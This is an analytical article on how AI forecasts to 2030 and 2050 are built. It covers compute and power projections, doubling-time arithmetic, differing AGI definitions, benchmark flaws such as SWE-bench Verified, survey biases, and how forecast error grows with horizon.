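# Forecasting AI to 2030 and 2050: how long-range projections are built and how far to trust them

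## What a forecast to 2030 or 2050 consists of

AI forecasting means estimating how capable AI systems will become, how much computing power developers will devote to them, and how widely the rest of the economy will use them. Research groups, international agencies and online forecasting platforms publish these estimates. Most look ahead to about 2030, though a few extend to 2050 or beyond, based on much less evidence.

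Forecasts for nearly the same milestone can differ by decades. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Six months earlier, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had given 2050 as its median date for an AI that beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation.

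Only part of that gap is real disagreement. To judge how much, a reader has to know which milestone each group was forecasting, what conditions it attached, whether its year is a midpoint or a most likely value, and when it made the forecast. Timing matters a good deal here because the panel answered before METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, released a new report on the pace of progress inside the AI company Anthropic. That report was the main reason Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a small group, moved their dates forward.

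### From spending to economic effect

Most forecasts follow the same chain of reasoning. Spending buys compute, which combines with better methods to give effective compute. More effective compute makes AI more capable, companies and households use those capabilities, and that use changes output and jobs. Many forecasters cover only two or three of these links.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. They count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit the training data. Developers usually measure a training run's size by its total number of operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²² in four months, and 10,000 such chips perform about 10²⁶. Real chips fall short of their rated speed because they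 spend part of that time waiting for data. Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys.

Better methods have much the same effect as more chips. If a developer triples its compute and also finds a way to reach the same result with half the operations, its effective compute rises sixfold, a factor of three from hardware multiplied by a factor of two from algorithmic progress. But nobody can say how much compute a new method saves without some measure of capability to hold constant. The AI Futures Project gave this as a reason when it replaced effective compute with a benchmark index as the default display of its forecasting model in August 2026.

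A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The AI Futures modellers assume that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of ECI points. If so, steady gains from hardware require compute to keep multiplying, and a slowdown in spending would slow capability growth unless better methods made up the difference.

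Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to how AI is used, which is the next link in the forecast. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes AI look more capable than it is in the messy work of real companies. He relies on usage data from OpenAI and Google and has little from Anthropic, so his case covers only part of the industry.

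The chain also loops back on itself. Revenue from AI products pays for more compute, and AI that helps with research speeds up algorithmic progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, treat the second loop as a main source of disagreement: a modeller's view of how fast AI can automate research largely decides whether the model produces gradual gains or a sudden burst. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

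For 2030, a forecaster can partly observe the first link. A data centre that will train models in 2028 or 2029 needs land and a power supply well in advance, and chipmakers take orders before they deliver. Construction sites, permits and company accounts therefore give some idea of future capacity, though plans slip and customers cancel. There is less evidence for the later links. Past results show how capability has responded to compute, but a forecaster has to assume that the relation will hold for a few more years. Even an exact count of chips would leave capability uncertain, because the same amount of compute can produce systems of quite different ability.

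A forecast to 2050 can't draw on chip orders, because nobody has placed any that far ahead. The forecaster has to assume how long AI spending can grow faster than the economy, how far price-performance will improve, whether today's methods will still work and what governments will permit. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement, and they list what could end it: a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tight credit, public backlash or regulation. It is easy to imagine none of these happening in the four years to 2030, but it would be surprising if none happened in the twenty-four years to 2050.

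### Doubling times and ranges

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The time it takes to double is its doubling time, and a forecaster who trusts the trend needs only one formula:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present value)

The AI Futures Project's August update, for example, tracked coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up engineers, to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the modellers assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

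Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months.

Changing the inputs one at a time shows that uncertainty about how much AI helps engineers today moves the date far more than uncertainty about what an Automated Coder requires. The group's full model puts the required uplift at 32 in the median case, and using that target lengthens the wait by less than four months. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo weighed a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low, against an internal Anthropic survey that averaged 4. With a present uplift of 4, the wait is 13 months, and with 1.04 it is about 44.

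The formula also suggests why forecasts to 2050 need other tools. If uplift minus 1 kept doubling every five months until the end of 2049, it would exceed 10¹⁶, a number with no sensible meaning for a team of programmers. The trend has to slow at some point before then, but the formula doesn't show when.

A forecaster who is unsure spreads probability over many years. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which it reaches 10% and 90%, so the range between them holds 80% of the probability. For AI milestones, this range usually extends further after the median than before it, because an event cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late or never. In his August forecast, Brendan Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, so his 90th percentile falls after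 January 2035.

Because of that long tail, the most likely single year comes earlier than the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) added a note explaining this seven months after publication, because readers had taken the title as a prediction of when AGI (artificial general intelligence) would arrive. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

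### What counts as arrival

AGI means, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but every forecaster sets a different test for it. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" without specifying what "most" covers. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much stricter test. The system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists.

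AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. As defined, HLMI is a harder target than the institute's AGI, because it includes physical work and rules out a machine that costs more than a person. Yet *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the researchers' median as 2042, eight years earlier than the panel's. The definitions cannot explain this gap, since the harder target should have the later date. The two groups had different members and answered different questions more than a year apart.

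The same AI Impacts survey included a question on full automation of labour, the point at which machines could take over every occupation. Here the median was 2098. This is odd, since occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The surveyors told readers that the reason for the gap was unclear. Sarma and colleagues explain a similar gap in an earlier round by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but as Portfolio reports the question, it concerned what machines could do, not what employers would actually hand over. I̶t̶

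 does not help that HLMI has a second definition in circulation, which Sarma and colleagues also use: machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a far lower bar than every task.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it spreads into widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

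### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives a probability or a range for a future outcome. A conditional forecast does so only for the case where a stated condition holds. For example, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with a verified record of unusually accurate predictions. The respondents estimated how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions and how society would be affected.

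Both of the dates at the start of this section depend on a condition, which is easily lost when people repeat the date. The AI Futures Project's dates hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group settled on this condition in August 2026 and admitted that it had been unclear before, because its documents implied an allowance for slowdowns while some of the authors had explicitly assumed none. The commentator Zvi similarly writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that his own estimates would lengthen if companies or governments acted together to limit the pace.

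The panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% (half of 80%) than 50%. The panel's conditional 75% mark falls in 2065, which gives an unconditional chance of 60% by then. So the unconditional chance must reach 50% between 2050 and 2065, though this is approximate because it multiplies medians from different questions. Both opening dates would be later without their conditions.

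A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. *AI 2027*, the best-known example, was written one period at a time, rewritten from scratch, and given two endings. It aims to be accurate but describes its story as "one of many possible futures". A detailed story is very likely to be wrong somewhere. If ten independent details are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is only about 11%.

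Other scenario writers produce a set of futures that differ in ways they choose. The think tank CFG began with 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI, much as climate and energy planners first list the driving forces behind their scenarios. Such a set is most useful to planners. Defence staffs prepare for contingencies without first agreeing how likely each one is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments do the same for AGI.

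### The main sources

Forecasters have no settled method for making these projections. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compared five groups of forecasters and judged none of their forecasts especially reliable. Apart from the groups already introduced, the main sources are Metaculus, a platform that combines its users' predictions, and three public bodies: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UK Government Office for Science and the International Energy Agency (IEA). The sources that project physical quantities, such as compute or electricity, stop at 2030 or 2035. Forecasts for 2050 are mainly arrival dates, which come from models and people's judgement.

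| Source | Quantity forecast | Furthest year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Training compute, its inputs and AI capability | 2030 | Trend extrapolation, checked against supply limits |
| METR | Length of task that AI can complete | About 2030 | Trend fitted to test results |
| AI Futures Project | Arrival of the Automated Coder and later milestones | No fixed limit | Simulation model, adjusted by judgement |
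| Forecasting Research Institute | Arrival of AGI; effects on society | 2100 | Repeated panel of experts, superforecasters and the public |
| AI Impacts | Arrival of HLMI and full automation of labour | No fixed limit | Survey of published AI researchers |
| Metaculus | Dates on which AI passes specified tests | Varies by question | Combined predictions of users |
| OECD | Possible levels of AI capability | 2030 | Scenarios |
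| UK Government Office for Science | Possible states of AI and their effects | 2030 | Scenarios |
| IEA | Electricity use of data centres | 2035 | Energy model with several cases |

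## What a single year's reports can and cannot show

Forecasters take many of their starting figures from reports on the state of AI in a single year, such as annual indexes, industry surveys and the test results that AI companies release with their products. A steep rise in 2025 does not show that the same rate will continue until 2030 or 2050, though it is tempting to assume so.

The broadest of these publications is the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It takes most of its technical figures from public leaderboards, research papers and databases such as Epoch AI's. Its technical chapter mostly looks back at 2025, with a few results from as late as March 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of published research, also considers what AI might be able to do by 2030.

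The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 and published the results in August in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Respondents reported what their organisations had done with AI over the past year and what they expected over the next one to three years.

AI developers publish test scores when they release a model. They usually run the tests themselves and decide how to prompt the model, which makes it hard to compare one company's scores with another's. Stanford HAI notes that outside testers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers reported.

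### SWE-bench Verified, from launch to withdrawal

The history of one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, shows how much can go wrong when a test result becomes a headline. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real bug in a public software project. The model receives the project's code and a description of the bug, and writes a fix. Automatic tests, hidden from the model, then check that the bug is gone and the rest of the program still works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set, in which three engineers had checked each task, as a more reliable version of an older benchmark.

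Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) states on its introductory web page that AI performance on a set of software repair tasks "rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year". A news article, The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), repeated the figures. The report's technical chapter gives these percentages as shares of a human baseline, so 100% means level with people, although a reader would naturally take it to mean that AI could now complete almost every task. The best raw score in the chapter's chart of leading models is 76.8%, from Claude 4.5 Opus in February 2026, which leaves almost a quarter of the tasks unsolved. For such a score to be near 100% of the human baseline, that baseline must be around 80%.

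Even the raw scores depend on who runs the test. The same chapter gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of at least 77.2% in its account of the model's release, but 71.4% in the chart. A likely reason is the software around the model, which determines what tools it has and how much text it can process. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the group's own test runs, records a major upgrade of that software in February 2026. When Epoch retested key models, their scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed. Anyone who combined the old and new results would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for progress in AI.

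Sonnet's two scores differ by almost six percentage points, about as much as the top score had gained in half a year. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports that gain as six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The slow progress led the company to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

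OpenAI staff picked out 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention. One task's tests rejected any repair that lacked a function with a particular name, even if the repair worked. Other tests checked for extra features that the description didn't mention.

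OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in models' training data. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and it recalled a detail from the software's later release notes while working on one of them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

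About 82 of the full 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so a top score of 80.9% was already close to the limit. The slowdown in scores over those six months is therefore little evidence that progress in coding ability had slowed. Some of the earlier rise may have come from memorized answers, so it could overstate how much ability had improved.

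OpenAI sells coding models and had created the benchmark, so it was not a neutral auditor, but it published evidence against its own model and its own earlier work. Epoch AI, which had once estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed". The benchmark had been used to measure the best models for eighteen months. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that top scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish the models. No single test of this kind is likely to last from 2026 to 2030, so a forecaster has to combine several or use a measure without a maximum score.

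Stanford HAI's index also warns about faulty benchmarks, reporting error rates of up to 42%, the highest being for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the axis of the chart behind this figure is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of truly faulty items among the 50 that a detection method ranks as most suspect. If that is what the chart shows, the 42% applies only to those 50 questions, and the error rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

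### Changing definitions and self-reported results

Surveys have a different weakness. McKinsey has asked companies about their use of AI since 2017, which should give a forecaster nine yearly changes to work with. But it has changed its definition of AI use three times:

- In 2017, an organisation counted if it used AI at scale or in a core part of its business.
- In 2018 and 2019, it counted if it had built at least one AI capability into its processes or products.
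- From 2020, it had to have adopted AI in at least one business function.
- In 2025 and 2026, it had to use AI regularly in at least one function.

The reported share fell from 58% in 2019 to 50% in 2020, but the definition changed at the same time, so the fall is poor evidence that companies were giving up on AI. The current definition covers only one yearly change, from 88% to 89%. The US Census Bureau also reworded its question on business use of AI, so its figures from before and after the rewording are hard to compare too.

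The answers are also people's impressions of their own organisations. Of the respondents who described their personal use of AI at work, almost three-quarters were senior managers or executives. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Both figures could be right, since time an employee saves does not automatically become profit. But neither comes from company accounts, and an executive who approved the spending on AI may not judge its results objectively.

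Two of the four named authors lead QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business, so the firm profits when companies invest in AI. The flat profit figures do little to promote that business, but the commercial interest matters more in the report's advice. That advice draws on a comparison with 92 "high performers", respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant. Their organisations redesign workflows more often than others do. Redesigning workflows may well be useful advice, but the survey can't show that it caused the profits, and consulting firms sell this kind of work.

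Using several reports does not necessarily add evidence. Stanford HAI gives organisational adoption of AI as 88%, the same as McKinsey's figure for 2025. If Stanford HAI's index took its number from McKinsey's survey, the two publications contain only one measurement.

Readers also get this information late. McKinsey's May 2026 survey asked about the previous twelve months, so the answers covered a period that began in May 2025, fifteen months before publication. This delay matters more for AI than it would for a slow-moving industry. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will come too slowly to guide decisions if AI with transformative effects arrives in the late 2020s.

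### How error grows with distance

Even if an annual report's figures were exact, up to date and based on a stable definition, a forecaster who relied on it would have only one year's change to estimate the trend from. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a formula for how much this matters.

They studied the cost of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. On a logarithmic scale, a steady percentage fall is a straight line. The shocks are independent and have the same typical size every year. To forecast h years ahead, they average the last m yearly changes and project that average forward.

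The forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, each future year brings a new shock. The variance of the total, a measure of its spread, grows by the same amount every year, so after h years it is h times the variance of a single shock. Second, the estimated trend is slightly wrong, because past shocks affected it too. An average of m changes has 1/m of the variance of one shock. The forecaster repeats this mistake in every future year, so the error grows in proportion to h and its variance in proportion to h². Adding the two gives

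error variance = (h + h²/m) × variance of one yearly shock

The square root of the part in brackets gives the typical error, measured in yearly shocks. Starting from 2026, h is 4 for 2030 and 24 for 2050. A forecaster with only one yearly change has a typical error of √(4 + 16), or about 4.5 shocks, for 2030 and √(24 + 576), or about 24.5 shocks, for 2050.

| Past yearly changes used | Typical error 1 year ahead | 4 years ahead (2030) | 24 years ahead (2050) |
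|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 9.0 |

A longer history hardly improves a forecast for next year, but it greatly improves one for 2050, because 96% of the error variance in a 2050 forecast based on a single past change comes from misestimating the trend. In Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors, the typical yearly shock was 0.24 in natural logarithms. With shocks of that size, a 24-year cost forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 9 if it were based on ten past changes, and about 360 if it were based on only one.

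These numbers apply only if the forecaster already knows how large the shocks are. Normally the forecaster has to estimate that from the data too, and a single change can't show how much changes vary. To account for this estimate, Farmer and Lafond multiply the error variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. The formula works only with more than three. With ten, the typical errors rise from 2.4 to 2.7 for 2030 and from 9.0 to 10.2 for 2050.

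Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the records of 53 technologies. For each past year, they used the previous five changes to make a forecast and compared it with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks are not independent. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the results well.

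A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this simple time trend with Wright's law, under which a product's cost depends on how much of it manufacturers have made so far. Forecasts based on Wright's law were only slightly better. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction, so accounting for production did little to prevent large errors.

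There are several reasons to expect larger errors for AI. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen, so their results apply to technologies already known to be improving. Even among these, progress beyond about 11 years tended to be slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to show this. Their tests stopped at 20 years, short of the 24 years to 2050. They also forecast costs, which can keep falling by a constant percentage, whereas a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%.

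Stanford HAI reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, rose from under 10% in 2024 to 38.3% in 2025. Adding another 28 points each year would take the score past 100% in 2028, which is impossible. A forecaster could avoid this by choosing a curve that levels off, but one yearly change can't show where the levelling begins.

The most important assumption is that the underlying trend stays constant, in which case more history is always better. When Farmer and Lafond used longer histories, up to 16 past changes, forecast errors fell roughly as a constant trend would imply. They add that a shorter history can be better when the trend is changing.

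### Older reports and what followed

The 2024 edition of the AI Index listed competition-level mathematics and planning among the tasks on which AI still trailed people. The statement about mathematics would have been wrong as a forecast even for 2025. In 2024 an AI system scored 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a silver medal. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 and reached the gold standard, working in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit.

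The 2026 edition can't settle whether the 2024 statement still holds for planning, because its planning test compares AI with a specialised program, not with people. The test has 360 problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order or moving goods between places. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, a conventional planning program, solved 204. GPT-5's total fell to 152 when the researchers scrambled the problem descriptions, which should have made no difference.

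The 2026 edition also lists weaknesses. On one test of reading analogue clocks, the best model was right about half the time, compared with about 90% for people. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. These are useful facts about early 2026, but forecasters have no more reason to assume these weaknesses will last until 2030 than they had in 2024 to assume that AI would stay weak at mathematics.

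Readers can also expect too much change. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents from organisations using AI thought it would reduce their total workforce within a year. Tinkoff and colleagues report that in 2026 only 14% said it had. To check whether a different mix of respondents could explain the gap, the researchers looked at 552 people who had answered both surveys, and found the same pattern. An even larger share of the 2026 respondents, 39%, expected a reduction over the following year. If people inside these organisations could be this wrong about one year, their current expectations are little help in forecasting employment in 2030.

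### When the newest figures deserve more weight

All of this could lead a forecaster to rely too much on old data. If a trend has changed, as AI capability trends seem to have done around 2024, the earlier data reflect conditions that no longer exist. Some forecasters have made this mistake and given recent progress too little weight.

Farmer and Lafond's formula can be used to calculate how large a change in trend must be before the newest year becomes the better guide. Suppose the trend shifts just before the last of ten yearly changes. The ten-year average then includes nine changes from the old trend, so it misses nine-tenths of the shift and repeats that error in every future year. A forecast from the newest change alone avoids this bias but has much more random error. The two forecasts are equally good when the shift is about 1.05 times the size of a yearly shock. For transistors, costs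 would suddenly have to start falling about 1.5 times as fast as before.

A shift in the trend is hard to recognise from one year's data, because a year that differs from the old trend by about one shock looks just like an ordinary good or bad year. Two more years help a great deal. With three years on the new trend, a forecast based on those years alone beats the ten-year average once the shift exceeds about 0.7 of a shock, and the forecaster has three results to compare with the old pattern instead of one. A surprising annual report is therefore a good reason to look for other evidence of a change, such as a new training method or a jump in spending, but not enough reason to replace the trend.

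Recent reports are much more useful for fixing the starting point. For a forecaster with ten past changes, using a starting figure that is a year out of date raises the typical error by about 16% for 2030 but by less than 4% for 2050. A forecaster looking to 2030 should therefore want the latest reliable measurement, while one looking to 2050 would gain more from a longer history.

Planners can also use annual reports to notice when their assumptions no longer hold. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing the warning signs in advance. One of their examples is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, which would be a reason to reconsider forecasts that put advanced AI far in the future. When a survey repeats a question with the same definition, as McKinsey did on workforce cuts, readers can check the expectations in one edition against the results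 in the next.

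## Projecting computing power to 2030

To project training compute, forecasters usually extend its past growth and then check whether anyone could supply what continued growth would require. Epoch AI did both in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.1-fold a year. It started its projection from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of growth at that rate would multiply this about 4,750-fold, to roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. These figures count only physical operations, so effective compute would grow faster.

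Such a projection is very sensitive to the growth rate. At threefold a year, the same starting point leads to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and at fivefold to 6 × 10²⁹, more than twenty times as much. Past growth also doesn't show whether the electricity grid could power the predicted runs. An estimate of supply addresses that question, but it gives only the largest run a developer could carry out, and developers may choose something smaller. If the trend implies a larger run than suppliers could support, the forecaster has to lower it. If supply is ample, the trend can continue for as long as someone is willing to pay for the runs.

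### From gigawatts to FLOP

Power companies plan in gigawatts and AI developers count FLOP, so the forecaster has to convert one into the other:

training FLOP = number of chips × rated operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training

The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which most large developers were using in 2024. It draws 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server's other equipment, so one gigawatt (GW) can run about 714,000 chips. Each is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that rated speed a chip achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), more than 100 times as many as GPT-4's training run used.

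Epoch includes cooling and electrical losses, which raise the draw to about 1.7 kilowatts per chip and lower the result to 2.0 × 10²⁷. It then allows for a roughly fourfold gain in chips' energy efficiency by 2030, based on past improvement of about 1.28-fold a year. Training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process, doubles the output. Developers could also train for longer.

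| Assumptions, each added to the one above | FLOP from 1 GW | FLOP from 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit numbers, 100 days | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Chips four times as efficient | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 8-bit numbers | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 8.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 300 days of training | 4.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |

Epoch's own figures for 5 GW are slightly lower, at 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 100 days and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a little over 300 days.

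Output rises 24-fold from the first row to the last without any extra power. Epoch uses the same factor to estimate how much power the trend would require. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts (MW). A run 5,000 times larger would need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 GW.

### Epoch's four limits in 2024

Epoch estimated the largest training run that power, chip manufacturing, data and communication delay would each allow in 2030. It gave each estimate as a range that it considered 80% likely to contain the true limit.

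| Limit | Supply assumed for 2030 | Share for one run | Run length | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | All | 2–9 months | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | About 30 GW for AI in the central case | About 26% (16–40%) | 2–9 months | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | A world stock that can perform 2 × 10³⁰ to 4 × 10³¹ FLOP a year | About 26% (16–40%) | 2–9 months | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
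| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | All, since rivals can use the same data | Not a factor | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | Networks much like those of 2024 | Not a factor | Up to 9 months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The estimate of power for a training run spread across several sites starts with the capacity of all US data centres, which was about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might control a third of this and put 80% of its share, about 8 GW, into one training run.

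The 30 GW is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small change in either changes it a lot. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 12 GW would remain for AI and about 3 GW for the largest run. At 20% a year, the largest run could draw about 16 GW. Epoch's full range was 2 to 45 GW. The subtraction also assumes that AI gets only what other customers leave, but cloud companies could move capacity to AI if it paid better.

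A developer that splits a training run between sites has to keep the copies of the model synchronized. Each site processes part of a batch of data, then exchanges updates with the others. If an 11,000 km fibre-optic loop joined the main US data-centre regions, each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds, allowing about 240 million exchanges in 300 days. Epoch calculated that this would be enough for a run far larger than the available power could support. Links between sites would also need much more bandwidth than a single network switch provides, but Epoch thought this would be affordable compared with the cost of the chips.

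To perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months, a developer would need about 16 million H100s running with 8-bit numbers, or newer chips with the same total speed. Forecasts put H100 shipments in 2024 at 1.5 to 2 million. The main shortages were in the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and in the high-bandwidth memory itself. Silicon was less of a constraint, since even 2 million H100s would have used only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

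Suppliers were expanding both quickly, and Epoch projected that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its median case, one developer could use chips with the combined rated speed of about 100 million H100s for a single run in 2030. That would allow 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times what the trend required.

The data limit follows from two rules of thumb. A developer makes the best use of its compute with about 20 tokens of training data for each parameter, where a token is a short piece of text and a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in the model. Training then takes about six operations per parameter per token. With D tokens, the model should have D ÷ 20 parameters, so

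training FLOP = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is less than half of what the trend requires. Epoch therefore added images and video, equivalent to perhaps another 400 trillion tokens, and allowed for filtering, repeated use and the growth of the web. Nobody knows how useful a second of video is for training compared with a sentence of text. Compute rises with the square of the number of tokens, so a roughly 50-fold range in tokens becomes a roughly 2,600-fold range in compute. Epoch left out synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI models. It might remove the limit, though producing it could double the compute needed.

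A model's layers work one after another, so communication delays add up and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through, however many chips the developer owns. Larger batches help only up to a certain size, beyond which the extra data adds little to what the model learns. Epoch's basic calculation used batches of 60 million tokens and at least 120 microseconds per layer. The largest model that could finish training within nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters. It would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches at a tenth of a second each, for a total of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Accounting for delays between servers lowers this limit, and allowing larger batches raises it. The bottom of the final range is 15 times the trend figure.

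Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. That figure matches the trend almost exactly, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the supply estimate includes some of the same expectations as the trend. Epoch took many of its growth rates from the plans of utilities and chipmakers, which already expected demand from AI to grow.

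Epoch also left open whether anyone would pay for the necessary cluster, the linked group of chips that carries out a training run. It estimated the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The 2025 forecasts and the length of a training run

In September 2025 Epoch AI published a broader projection, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind had commissioned. Google builds data centres and sells AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion that growth will continue, though the researchers state that the views are their own. They found that training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and expected the largest models of 2030 to take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train. The accompanying summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, puts the cost of a cluster able to train such a model at more than $100 billion. The full report also gives a figure of $200 billion.

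The report describes its 2030 models as having 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of its day, which implies a starting point of 10²⁶ for its target of 10²⁹. But the largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. From there, compute would need to grow 2.9-fold a year to reach 10²⁹ by mid-2030, and 3.3-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹. Fourfold growth a year would lead to about 5 × 10²⁹. Both published forecasts could therefore be met even if growth slowed somewhat. It is hard to tell whether growth has already begun to slow, because companies have released little information about their largest runs since early 2025.

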